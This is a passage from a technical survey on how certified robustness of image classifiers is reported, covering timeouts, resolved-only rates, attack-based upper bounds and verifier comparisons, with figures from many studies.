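|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| SABR | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.33 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The average is 0.76, which Kaulen and colleagues regard as high enough to justify searching with cheap verifiers. The average hides a lot, however. The value of 1.00 for MTL-IBP on Tiny ImageNet comes from two networks, for which only 1 and −1 are possible if there are no ties. The 0.33 for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 comes from ten networks, and chance alone could easily produce it. At ε = 8/255, where complete verification adds little, CROWN is a good guide. At the smaller radii it is a poor guide for SABR and MTL-IBP, the methods that gain most from complete verification. (All these networks were already on a front, so they may be harder to rank than a random selection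 would be.)

Maleki and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same architecture and found that a stronger verifier removed the difference in their certified accuracy. The first network was trained with a method based on linear programming, and the second with a method based on semidefinite programming, a tighter but far slower relaxation. At ε = 0.1, a linear-programming verifier certified 82% of images for the first network and 42% for the second. A semidefinite verifier certified 88% for both, taking an average of five and a half hours per image. PGD found counterexamples for 12% of images on the first network and 10% on the second. R is therefore 88% for the first network and between 88% and 90% for the second, so the second network, which had seemed 40 points worse, is at least as robust on these images.

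Verifiers have no fixed order of strength. Ferrari and colleagues (2022) introduced MN-BaB in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* and compared it with older tools on 1,000 MNIST images. On a small convolutional network, the older tool ERAN verified 73.2% of images and MN-BaB 71.0%. The attack-based upper bound was also 73.2%, so ERAN had verified every image that could still be robust. On a much larger network, ERAN verified 0.5% and MN-BaB 19.2%, with an upper bound of 37.3%.

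One remedy is to run several verifiers and count an input as verified if any of them proves it. If all of them are sound, the combined V/N is still a lower bound on R and is at least as high as the best single result. In one experiment by Maleki and colleagues, the linear-programming verifier certified 14% of images, the semidefinite one 22%, and the two together 36%. The combined share is exactly the sum of the other two, so the two methods verified none of the same images. The convergence failures mentioned earlier explain why the tighter method missed images that the looser one verified.

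### Giving up early

Since timeouts can consume nearly all the computing time, Kaulen, König and Hoos built a predictor for three branch-and-bound verifiers that stops runs likely to time out. Every ten seconds, a random forest (a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees) estimates how likely the run is to reach the 600-second limit. It bases the estimate on the state of the run, including the number of open branches, the best bound so far and the time the last batch took. If its confidence in a timeout exceeds a threshold, the program stops the run and records the input as "unknown".

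With a threshold of 0.99, this saved 64% of running time on average across verifiers and benchmarks. The predictor caught 84% of the timeouts and wrongly stopped 5% of the solvable runs that lasted beyond ten seconds. Lower thresholds save more time and lose more results. For α,β-CROWN, which solved 5,785 tasks without early stopping, the totals over all eleven benchmarks are:

| Confidence threshold | Hours of computing | Solved tasks lost |
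|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 325.8 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 71.4 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 48.9 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 35.1 | 160 |

Solved tasks include counterexamples as well as proofs, so the loss in verified inputs is at most the number shown. At the strictest threshold, that number is 0.3% of the solved tasks, a small loss for cutting the computing time by more than three quarters.

Ten of the 17 losses, though, came from a single MNIST network on which α,β-CROWN had timed out only once, so the predictor had almost no timeouts to learn from. If all ten were proofs of robustness, early stopping lowered that network's certified accuracy on 1,000 images by one percentage point, while saving about a quarter of an hour. König (2025), whose thesis *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* includes the same study, warns that wrongly stopped runs might lead to inaccurate conclusions about a network's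 robustness.

The savings also leave out the time needed to collect training data for the predictors. Kaulen, König and Hoos simulated early stopping on runs they had already completed, and trained each predictor on four fifths of the tasks from the same benchmark. Someone with a new network would first have to run many inputs to the full time limit, unless a predictor trained on another network works just as well, which they did not test.

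De Palma and colleagues report a time limit of 1,800 seconds, but except on MNIST their program could stop a run well before that if it seemed likely to time out. Their 63.24% for MTL-IBP may therefore be less than V(1,800)/N, and another group could get a higher figure for the same network by running the same verifier for the full half hour.

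## Leaving unresolved inputs out of the denominator

A paper that leaves unresolved inputs out reports the resolved-only rate:

q = V/(V + F).

Certified accuracy, V/N, has the same numerator as q and a denominator at least as large, so q is never below V/N. For the MNIST network with 77 timeouts on 100 images, q is 19/23, or 82.6%, and V/N is 19/100, or 19%.

Unlike V/N, q is not a lower bound on the true robust accuracy R. It can also rise or fall as the time limit grows, because a new proof raises it and a new counterexample lowers it. Stopping the verifier before it finds the slower counterexamples may therefore give a higher q.

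The rate also depends on how hard researchers looked for counterexamples. If an incomplete verifier returns no counterexamples and nobody runs a separate attack, F contains only misclassified images. If the researchers also dropped those images, a single proof would make q equal to 100%.

### The size and direction of the error

Let ρ be the share of unresolved inputs on which the network is in fact robust. Then R = (V + ρU)/N. Since V = q(N − U),

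R = q(N − U)/N + ρU/N = q − (U/N)(q − ρ),

which gives

q − R = (U/N)(q − ρ).

Excluding unresolved inputs gives the true robustness rate only if every input is resolved or the unresolved inputs are robust exactly as often as the resolved ones. It overstates robustness when the unresolved inputs are robust less often and understates it when they are robust more often.

Suppose a verifier proves 60 of 100 inputs robust, finds counterexamples for 20 and times out on the other 20. Leaving out the timeouts gives a score of 60/80, or 75%. If the network is in fact robust on 5 of the unresolved inputs, its true robust accuracy on the 100 inputs is 65%, and the score overstates it by ten points. If the network is robust on 19 of them, its true robust accuracy is 79%, and the score understates it by four points.

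Exclusion can overstate R by at most q × U/N, when ρ = 0, and understate it by at most (1 − q) × U/N, when ρ = 1. For a given U/N, the possible overstatement therefore grows with q, while the possible understatement shrinks. For the CIFAR-10 network that Xiao and colleagues trained without a penalty on unstable ReLUs, V/N is 7.09% and PGD defeats the network on 68.72% of images, so q is 9.35%. R lies between 7.09% and 31.28%, so exclusion overstates robustness by at most 2.3 percentage points but may understate it by almost 22.

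### Why unresolved inputs are not a random sample

Verifiers tend to time out on inputs with a small margin or loose bounds. If timeouts were random instead, ρ would be close to q and excluding those inputs would do little harm.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) estimates several sources of difficulty for each task, including the smallest margin found by sampling, the looseness of interval bounds relative to that margin, the share of unstable units, and roughly how many input values the margin is sensitive to. In a benchmark of 90 tasks on fully connected MNIST networks, the last 16 had interval bounds several orders of magnitude looser than the rest. In a benchmark of convolutional networks, seven tasks that at most two of five verifiers could certify had margins sensitive to more than 1,000 input values. The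 sources also interact. Unstable units made little difference to the timeout rate when the margin depended on few input values.

These properties explain why a verdict is hard to reach, but most of them don't indicate what it would be. Troxell and colleagues also built 225 tasks that are robust by mathematical construction. In one family, the network's ReLUs come in pairs. Either ReLU in a pair can be off somewhere in the perturbation region, but the two are never both off at the same point, which guarantees the correct answer. A verifier that bounds them separately misses this guarantee. The verifier Marabou settled only 2 of the 14 tasks in this family within ten minutes each, although the network was robust on all of them.

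Attacks also raise ρ. Many evaluations run an attack before or during verification, which removes non-robust inputs from the unresolved group and leaves the robust ones in. Suppose a verifier can't decide 100 inputs, of which 40 are robust. Without an attack, ρ is 40%. An attack that finds counterexamples for 48 of the other 60 leaves 52 unresolved inputs, and ρ rises to 77%.

When the search for counterexamples is weak, unresolved inputs can be disproportionately non-robust. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) tested SYMPHONY, a general solver for mixed-integer programs. Most tasks that were expected to have a counterexample timed out, possibly because SYMPHONY lacks the specialised attacks that dedicated verifiers use. However, some robust tasks had also timed out. When the solver reused information from a task with a different ε, it settled 170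 earlier timeouts in the category where both tasks turned out to be robust.

So whether q overestimates or underestimates ρ depends on the network, the verifier and the attack, and a reader can't tell which from q alone.

### Unresolved inputs as missing data

Survey statisticians face the same problem when some people don't answer a question. They call data "missing not at random" if the chance that an answer is missing depends on the answer itself, even after accounting for everything they observed. Verification fits this description closely, because the missing answer is the sign of m(x), and the size of m(x) affects whether the verifier finishes.

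One way to handle missing answers without assuming anything about them is to count them all as "no", then all as "yes". In verification, this gives V/N and (V + U)/N, the lower and upper bounds on R from the first section.

The economist Charles Manski developed this approach into a field called partial identification, which studies what can be learned from data that are compatible with more than one answer. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) argues that researchers should state the resulting uncertainty openly. Weak assumptions usually give a range, and many researchers prefer an exact figure even if it rests on an assumption they can't defend. Manski calls this temptation "the lure of incredible certitude". Presenting a resolved-only rate as the network's robustness is a small example, since the rate is exact only if ρ = q.

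Testing 10,000 images instead of 100 makes q more precise but does not remove its bias. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) distinguishes uncertainty caused by a small sample from uncertainty caused by missing data, and notes that only better data, such as a sample with fewer missing values, reduces the second kind. A longer time limit or a stronger verifier can reduce the bias in q because it can reduce U/N.

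Critics usually object that worst-case bounds are too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried them on surveys with missing data in 1953 and gave them up for this reason. In verification, the objection applies to a network with 77% of its images unresolved, but hardly applies to the CIFAR-10 network that Xiao and colleagues trained with the penalty, where the bounds are 2.47 points apart.

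### A recent example from circuit discovery

Hadad, Katz and Bassan exclude timeouts from their robustness statistics in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They study circuits, the parts of a network that researchers believe produce a particular behaviour. A good circuit should give nearly the same output as the full network, even when the input changes slightly.

For each batch of three inputs, Hadad and colleagues removed components from the network one at a time, keeping each removal only if the circuit's output stayed within a set tolerance of the full network's. One version of the method, which took less computation, checked this on the three inputs alone. The other used α,β-CROWN to prove it for every input within ε of them. They then asked how many circuits from the first version were robust over the same regions.

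They report results only for batches on which this last check gave a definite verdict, and say that they do so "for fairness". They probably didn't want the method that needs less computation to score lower because the verifier ran out of time. The choice does not favour their own method, since counting timeouts as non-robust would have made the other method look worse by comparison.

The table shows the largest error that excluding unresolved inputs could have caused. The batch counts follow from the published percentages and sample sizes. The last column gives the worst-case bounds on the share of robust circuits.

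| Experiment | Batches | Timed out | Reported share, q | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 1 | 19.2% | 19.0–20.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 1 | 46.5% | 46.0–47.0% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 129 | 2 | 27.6% | 27.1–28.7% |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 100 | 5 | 9.5% | 9.0–14.0% |

Excluding unresolved inputs barely changes the figures for the three image classification sets. For TaxiNet, the reported 9.5% could be half a percentage point too high or 4.5 points too low. The version that used proofs reached 100% on all four sets, so its advantage doesn't depend on how timeouts are scored.

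Timeout rates were higher when Hadad and colleagues varied the tolerance. For TaxiNet they report an average of 8.6% over five settings, which would allow an error of at most 8.6 points in a typical setting. The rate was much higher at the tightest tolerance, where the reported robust share of 32.1%, with a standard error of 5.2 points, fits 26 robust circuits out of 81. That leaves 19 timeouts out of 100, which is also the number needed to match the published average. The robust share at that setting could therefore be anywhere from 26% to 45%.

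A further experiment had many more timeouts. Circuit researchers must decide what values to give the components outside the circuit, and a common choice is zero. Hadad and colleagues tested whether circuits found this way still matched the full network when those components took any values that inputs within ε could produce. On CIFAR-10 they raised the time limit for this check from 45 to 120 seconds, and still excluded 31% of batches. The reported share is 46.4%, or 32 of 69 batches, so the share over all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 63%. (The true range may be narrower. They dropped a batch if the check timed out either for these circuits or for circuits found with average values in place of zeros, so some of the 31 batches may have had a verdict for one of the two.)

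### Other choices of denominator

Some papers divide by the number of correctly classified inputs instead of all N. The result equals V/N divided by ordinary accuracy, and it measures only how often the verifier can prove robustness on inputs the network classifies correctly. A network that is right on half of its inputs and verified on a quarter of them all scores 50%. Unlike excluding timeouts, this introduces no unknown bias, because anyone who knows the ordinary accuracy can convert the figure back to V/N.

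*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a denominator that looks similar but leaves out more inputs. Its verifier handles attackers who may change a few pixels by any amount, so ε here is the number of pixels. The paper reports verifying 2,799 of 3,189 "candidate instances", or 87.8%. The candidates exclude misclassified images and images with a known adversarial example within the budget. All 390 candidates without a proof were timeouts. The rate is therefore V/(V + U), which leaves out the falsified inputs and keeps the unresolved ones, the opposite of the resolved-only rate.

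One of their networks, a convolutional classifier for the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST, shows how much the choice matters. The attacker may change five pixels. Out of 100 images, the network misclassified 17, and another 34 had known adversarial examples. FocusBranch verified 34 of the rest and timed out on the other 15.

| Denominator | Images | Verified share |
|---|---|---|
| All images, N | 100 | 34.0% |
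| Resolved images, V + F | 85 | 40.0% |
| Correctly classified images | 83 | 41.0% |
| Correctly classified and resolved images | 68 | 50.0% |
| Candidates, V + U | 49 | 69.4% |

The candidate rate makes sense as a score for a verifier, which is how Deng and colleagues use it. No verifier can prove robustness where a counterexample exists, so it would be odd to count such inputs against the tool. Every truly robust input is a candidate, so V/(V + U) is a lower bound on c, the share of truly robust inputs that the verifier proves robust. But the rate is a poor measure of the network's robustness, because a better attack would remove candidates and raise the rate without any new proofs.

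When timeouts stay in the denominator, giving up early can't inflate the rate. FocusBranch skips an image and records a timeout if it predicts a running time of more than twice the limit. Deng and colleagues note that this can only reduce the number of images they verify. If timeouts were left out of the denominator, the same shortcut could raise the rate.

Comparisons between verifiers sometimes use only the inputs that all of them solved. If the verifiers are sound, they agree on those inputs, so their verified shares are identical and only their running times can differ. The common set may also be tiny and unrepresentative. König ran five verifiers on CPUs for 2,500 tasks from MNIST networks with ReLUs. At least one verifier solved 1,913 of the tasks, but all five solved only 42. Proofs made up 91% of the 1,913 results but only 4 of the 42, so a comparison on the common set would mostly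 have measured how fast the verifiers find counterexamples. On CIFAR-10, at least one verifier solved 972 tasks, but all five solved none in common.

Averaging each tool's running time over only the inputs it solved has the opposite flaw, because a tool that solves more hard inputs gets a worse average. Deng and colleagues compared FocusBranch with an older verifier, CoVerD+top-t-GP, with parallel computing switched off. On one MNIST network with a budget of six pixels, the older tool verified one of 60 candidates in under 0.1 seconds, while FocusBranch verified three in an average of 313.5 seconds. By these averages, the older tool was thousands of times faster, but FocusBranch was 3.2 times faster on the one image that both verified.

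Counting each timeout as the full 1,800 seconds gives averages of about 1,770 seconds for the older tool and 1,726 for FocusBranch. These averages still underestimate the time needed to finish, by an unknown amount, because the unfinished runs would have taken longer than 1,800 seconds. But both now cover the same 60 images, so a tool can't lower its average by timing out on the slow ones. Troxell and colleagues count timeouts this way in their average running times.

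### When exclusion is defensible

Excluding unresolved inputs is reasonable if the verifier stopped for a reason unrelated to the input, such as a power cut that interrupts runs in random order. Running out of memory usually does depend on the input, since hard inputs tend to create more branches and need more memory. An unsupported operation normally affects every input to a network, leaving no resolved inputs for calculating a rate.

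Excluding unresolved inputs is also harmless if the largest error it can cause is small compared with other uncertainty in the result. In the MNIST row of the circuit experiment, exclusion can shift the figure by at most 0.8 points, while the standard error is 4.0. For TaxiNet, the possible shift is 4.5 points and the standard error is 3.0, so the timeouts add more uncertainty than the sample size does.

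Researchers can also estimate ρ instead of assuming that it equals q. They could run the verifier for much longer on a random sample of the unresolved inputs. Suppose they rerun 100 of 2,000 timeouts with ten times the time limit and get 60 proofs, 10 counterexamples and 30 further timeouts. Apart from sampling error, ρ then lies between 60% and 90%, so the timeouts add less than a third as much width to the range for R as they did before. Rerunning the sample also takes much less computation than rerunning all 2,000.

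A paper that reports q should also give N and the unresolved share U/N for each network and setting. A reader can then calculate certified accuracy as q(1 − U/N) and add U/N to get the upper bound. An average timeout rate over several settings is not enough, as the 19 timeouts behind TaxiNet's 8.6% show. The paper should also give the time limit, explain why inputs went unresolved, and state whether it dropped misclassified inputs before calculating the rate.

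## Reporting a verified lower bound with an attack-based upper bound

A paper can save its readers that calculation by printing both bounds on the true robust accuracy R, V/N and 1 − F/N.

### Building the interval

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, provide the counts for every step. For one MNIST classifier, with all 10,000 test images and ε = 0.3, the steps are:

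1. Attack every input. The classifier got 206 images wrong without any perturbation, and three strong attacks found counterexamples for another 1,576.
2. Run the verifier on the survivors. α,β-CROWN proved the network robust on 8,171 of the remaining 8,218 images.
3. Pool the counterexamples input by input, so that an input counts as falsified if any method found a counterexample for it. A slower search on the 47 leftover images succeeded on 20 of them, which brings F to 206 + 1,576 + 20 = 1,802.
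4. Report V/N and 1 − F/N, which are 81.71% and 81.98%.

Attacks run first because they usually take seconds, while a verifier may use its whole time limit on an image that isn't robust. Skipping the images that an attack falsifies doesn't reduce the number verified, because a sound verifier could never verify them. Each counterexample needs to be checked, because an invalid one would make the upper bound too low.

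The width of the interval is the unresolved share, U/N. Here it is 0.27 percentage points, for the 27 images that nobody settled.

An experiment by Tjeng and colleagues shows the same relation over a wider range. They set the smallest weights of an MNIST network to zero, which makes verification easier, and ran their verifier on each version at ε = 0.1. (They report errors, which the tables here convert to accuracies.)

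| First-layer weights set to zero | V/N | 1 − F/N | Width | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.19% | 85.64% | 16.45 points | 16.45% |
| 50% | 74.75% | 85.40% | 10.65 points | 10.65% |
| 80% | 81.74% | 84.97% | 3.23 points | 3.23% |
| 90% | 81.24% | 82.03% | 0.79 points | 0.79% |

Each row describes a slightly different network, so R may change along with the width. In the last row, the lower bound fell even though fewer images timed out, and Tjeng and colleagues think the network had probably become less robust.

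### Narrowing it

For a fixed network, a stronger attack lowers the upper bound, a tighter incomplete verifier raises the lower bound, and giving a complete verifier more time can do either.

Even the solver inside the verifier matters. Tjeng and colleagues ran their verifier with three different solvers on the MNIST network whose R is exactly 95.62%:

| Solver | V/N | 1 − F/N | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
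| GLPK | 92.70% | 96.50% | 3.80 points |
| Cbc | 95.18% | 95.70% | 0.52 points |
| Gurobi | 95.62% | 95.62% | 0 |

GLPK and Cbc are free, and Gurobi is commercial. All three intervals contain the true value. PGD alone gives an upper bound of 95.89% for this network, so anyone limited to GLPK could have narrowed the interval by 0.61 percentage points by also running PGD, which takes little compute.

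Pooling results from different verifiers also improves the lower bound. On the first network in the sparsity experiment, an older verifier certified 372 images on which the new one timed out. Counting those images raises the lower bound from 69.19% to 72.91%.

### Where the counterexamples come from

Of the sources of counterexamples, PGD takes the least computation. It starts from a random point in the perturbation region and succeeds only if that point leads to a counterexample. Tjeng and colleagues found that its success rate drops sharply when the nearest counterexample is almost ε away from the original image, probably because few starting points then lead to one.

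The verifier settled every test image for four networks, which made it possible to measure how much PGD misses. The networks share an architecture, but each was trained separately for a different radius.

| ε | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy, R | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 points |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 points |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 points |
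| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 points |

Tjeng and colleagues also point out that someone could exploit this weakness by training a network to have counterexamples just inside ε, which would make it look robust under PGD when it isn't.

AutoAttack reduces the risk by combining four attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, built it from two versions of PGD that need no manual tuning, the FAB attack, and Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients. They combined different attacks because some networks resist one attack almost completely but not the others, and because two attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different images. AutoAttack therefore counts an image as falsified if any of the four succeeds, which is the same pooling as in step 3.

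The verifier also supplies counterexamples. When branch and bound computes a lower bound on the margin, it also identifies the perturbed input where that bound would occur. The real network sometimes misclassifies that input. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma and colleagues combine this check with another attack inside the verifier and a 40-step PGD attack beforehand. They count a network as empirically robust on an input only if all three fail to find a counterexample.

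BaB-Attack, the slower search in the MNIST example, looks for a combination of ReLU states, each on or off, that contains a counterexample. A verifier usually splits the branch with the worst bound first and builds a wide, shallow tree, because a proof has to cover every branch. Zhang and colleagues need only one counterexample, so their program searches deep into the tree. It splits several ReLUs at a time, discards branches whose bounds rule out a counterexample, and continues with a limited selection of the rest, favouring those with the lowest bounds. A mixed-integer solver then searches the much smaller problems that remain.

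The program also runs quick attacks and keeps a pool of perturbed images that almost change the network's answer. It takes one of these images, frees the ReLUs whose states vary most across the pool, and has the solver search for a better setting of those ReLUs. This made the largest difference on a second MNIST network with 616 leftover images, where the deep search alone found 6 counterexamples and the full method found 32.

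Across six adversarially trained networks, 3,200 images were left unresolved. BaB-Attack found counterexamples for 88 of them, which lowered the upper bounds by 0.01 to 0.32 percentage points. For the hardest CIFAR-10 network, the lower bound is still 9.00% and the upper bound 20.81%. Zhang says in the slides *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks* that the method is now part of α,β-CROWN.

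### Why pooling has to happen per input

Either PGD or the verifier can give the tighter upper bound. Xiao and colleagues list both figures for each of their networks. For an MNIST network trained with ℓ1 regularisation (a penalty on large weights) at ε = 0.1, PGD gives an upper bound of 95.25% and the verifier 95.98%, because the verifier ran out of time on images that PGD could break. For their control network at ε = 0.2, the verifier gives 90.71% and PGD 93.14%.

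A reader can take the smaller upper bound in each case, but pooling the falsified images may give a lower one. On the ℓ1-regularised network, PGD falsified 475 of the 10,000 images and the verifier falsified 402. Both totals include the 100 images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. If the verifier's other 302 images were all among those PGD falsified, pooling would leave the bound at 95.25%. If none were, F would be 777 and the bound would fall to 92.23%. The published totals don't show how many of these images overlap, so computing the pooled bound requires the results for each image.

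Pooling never gives a worse bound than the better of its sources, but it sometimes gives no improvement. In the experiments by Tjeng and colleagues, for example, the verifier found a counterexample for every image that PGD had broken.

### Intervals that close

Tjeng and colleagues established the first exact robust accuracy for an MNIST classifier under this kind of perturbation, 95.62%. Their lower and upper bounds also matched at the three larger radii in the PGD comparison and for an adversarially trained network with two hidden layers. Verifying the full test set took about ten hours on eight processors for that network and for the 95.62% network.

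On their largest network, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 107,496 units, only 31 of 10,000 images timed out at ε = 8/255, so R lies between 22.40% and 22.71%. Zhang and colleagues later tested this network with newer tools and left only one image unresolved. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network from the same experiments, they resolved all 36 images that had timed out and showed that R is exactly 50.15%.

Most of these networks had certified training, which often leaves a narrow interval, as it did for the TAPS network. Another way to narrow the interval is to change the kind of network. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) uses networks whose weights are −1, 0 or 1 and whose hidden units output 0 or 1, so verification becomes a problem in pure logic. Jia and Rinard extended a logic solver to handle the counting constraints these networks produce (for example,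 "this unit is on if at least five of its inputs are on") and trained the networks to keep those constraints simple.

With a limit of 120 seconds, no image timed out in any of the eight verification runs, and solving took less than a hundredth of a second per image on average. True robust accuracy was often far below accuracy under PGD. For the small MNIST network at ε = 0.3, true robust accuracy was 66.42%, compared with 80.70% under PGD.

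PGD is at a particular disadvantage on such networks because the step from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so the attack has to follow an approximate one. An overstatement of 14 points is therefore not typical of ordinary networks, but it shows that the attack figure alone can be a poor estimate of robust accuracy.

### Printing the counts

The two bounds don't show why inputs stayed unresolved. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) does this by listing robust, non-robust, unknown and timed-out inputs in a table next to both bounds. The tests used 100 images per network with a limit of 120 seconds. In the main experiments, ε limits the overall Euclidean size of the perturbation instead of the change to each value, but the inputs are counted the same way.

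| Network | Robust | Not robust | Unknown | Timed out | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 units | 87 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 82% | 84% |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 20 units | 44 | 16 | 3 | 37 | 42% | 82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20 layers of 100 units | 86 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 61% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 86 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 27% | 27% |

Unknown and timed-out results need different remedies. The verifier moves through the network's linear regions around an image and, in each one, computes the nearest point on any boundary between two classes. If that point lies outside the region, it may not be on the real boundary, and the verifier can't determine whether a counterexample exists. More time wouldn't settle the seven unknown results on the Fashion-MNIST network, but it might settle many of the 37 timeouts in the second row.

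Fromherz and colleagues count an image as "robust" if the network's answer is stable, even if it is wrong, so the "robust" column is not V. The CIFAR-10 network is stable on 86 images but both stable and correct on 27, and the lower bound counts only those 27.

For the upper bound, Fromherz and colleagues ran PGD on the correctly classified images that all three verifiers in their comparison left unresolved. This is why the first row has five unresolved images but a gap of only two points. For each of the other three images, either the network misclassified the original image or another method found a counterexample.

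### A gap that much computing left open

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, investigated whether fast incomplete verifiers perform poorly because they take shortcuts or because of the kind of approximation they use. They computed the tightest possible approximation that treats each ReLU separately, solving a linear program for every unit on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years, and some of the intervals between the verified and attack-based bounds were still very wide.

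The networks below all classify MNIST digits and have two hidden layers of 100 units each. The first lower bound comes from a fast approximation, the second from the tightest approximation, and the third from the complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues with a limit of one hour per image. The upper bound comes from the counterexamples that verifier found.

| Training | ε | Fast approximation | Tightest approximation | Complete verifier | Upper bound |
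|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 51.33% | 79.57% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 0.61% | 2.05% | 5.96% | 46.63% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63% | 83.75% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 85.55% |

For the ordinary network at ε = 0.05, R could be anywhere from about 6% to 47%, although the network has only 200 hidden units. The certified network is the same size, but its lower and upper bounds are equal, so size does not explain the gaps for the other networks.

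The tightest approximation raised the lower bound by at most about ten points, well short of what the complete verifier achieved. Salman and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind face a barrier that better algorithms alone can't remove. However, the barrier applies only to approximations that treat ReLUs one at a time and consider only the range of each unit's input. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes a tighter approximation that still treats ReLUs one at a time but gets past the barrier, and a fast verifier based on it. More computing time therefore narrows an interval only if the method can use it.

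### Quoting the upper bound alone

Many robustness tables give only the result of an attack. The public leaderboard RobustBench covers more than 120 defences. For each one, it lists the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). "Best known" means the lowest figure any evaluation has produced, so both figures are upper bounds.

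An attack-only figure counts every unresolved input as robust, and if nobody has run a verifier, every input in the figure is unresolved. On the hardest CIFAR-10 network in the BaB-Attack experiments, the three standard attacks give an upper bound of 21.07% on robust accuracy, but fewer than half of the images in that figure have been proved robust.

Attack-based figures can hide large changes in robustness. R. Jia and Rinard trained one binarized CIFAR-10 architecture in several ways for ε = 8/255, varying how the attack used in training approximates the missing gradient. Three versions scored 22.79%, 24.98% and 24.69% under PGD, while exact verification gave 11.13%, 14.70% and 20.08%. The third version scored slightly lower than the second under PGD but is more robust by over five percentage points.

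The argument for reporting only attack results is that many networks are too large to verify. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend their own method for networks that need a precise assessment, not for large vision models. For those models the lower bound would be close to zero, so the attack result is the only informative figure. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes the usual precautions, which are to use several kinds of attack, adapt them to the defence, and check that they have converged. These precautions tighten the upper bound, but it is still an upper bound, so "no counterexample found" would be a more accurate heading than "robust accuracy".

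### Not a confidence interval

If the verdicts are correct, R for the particular set of test images is certain to lie between the two percentages. This range looks like a 95% confidence interval, but it allows for missing verdicts rather than sampling error.

R can also lie near either end of the verification interval, so the midpoint is not the most likely value. On the smaller of the two CIFAR-10 networks that Zhang and colleagues revisited, 35 of the 36 previously unresolved images were robust, which put R almost at the top of the old interval. On the larger network, only three of the 31 unresolved images were robust, 27 had counterexamples and one is still open, so R was near the bottom.

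Sampling error can add to the uncertainty left by unresolved images. For the CIFAR-10 network tested by Fromherz and colleagues, the lower and upper bounds are both 27%, but they come from only 100 images. If those were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the network's robust accuracy on images of the same kind would run from about 18% to 36%. For the nine-layer MNIST network, sampling error applies to both bounds and widens the range from 42–82% to roughly 32–90%.

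## When verdicts are wrong or only probably right

The interval from V/N to 1 − F/N is certain to contain R only if every verdict used to compute it is correct. A false "robust" verdict raises the lower bound above what the verifier has proved. A false counterexample lowers the upper bound, possibly below R.

The harm also depends on how many inputs stayed unresolved. Suppose a verifier wrongly calls a inputs robust and fails to verify m inputs that are robust. Then

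V/N = R + (a − m)/N.

If a is smaller than m, V/N is still below R and the published figure looks normal. But nobody knows m, so the bound is not guaranteed. Similarly, if there are b false counterexamples and h non-robust inputs with no known counterexample, then 1 − F/N = R + (h − b)/N.

### Bounds that cross

Suppose a verifier reports that 70 of 100 images are robust, and a separate attack reports counterexamples for 35 of the same 100. The lower bound on robust accuracy is then 70% and the upper bound is 65%, which is impossible. Since 70 + 35 = 105, at least five images have both verdicts, and one of the two must be wrong for each of those images.

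Five is the minimum. Suppose an image-by-image comparison finds eight such images, and running the network on their counterexamples shows that seven are genuine. Then seven "robust" verdicts and one counterexample were false, which leaves V = 63, F = 34 and three unresolved images. The corrected interval is 63% to 66% if the remaining verdicts are right, but that is doubtful because the verifier returned "robust" for 7 of the 34 images with genuine counterexamples.

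Errors don't always make the bounds cross. If the verifier had called only 50 images robust, the bounds would have been 50% and 65%, even with the same eight contradictions. Attacking first and verifying only the images that survive saves time, but no image can then get both verdicts, so researchers can't use contradictions to find errors. They can restore this check by also running the verifier on some falsified images, with its built-in attack switched off.

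### Rounding and the deployed network

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round after nearly every operation. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't store 100,000,001 exactly. Changing the order to (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Networks add up many products, and different chips and libraries may add them in different orders. If the margin at some perturbed input is close to zero, its sign can depend on the chip or library used.

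Manino and colleagues note that ONNX, the standard file format for networks in VNN-COMP, doesn't fix the order of operations. They translated some of the competition's networks into C code and replayed the known counterexamples. For 2 of 208 tasks, none of the counterexamples still worked. A counterexample can therefore be valid for one implementation of a network and invalid for another.

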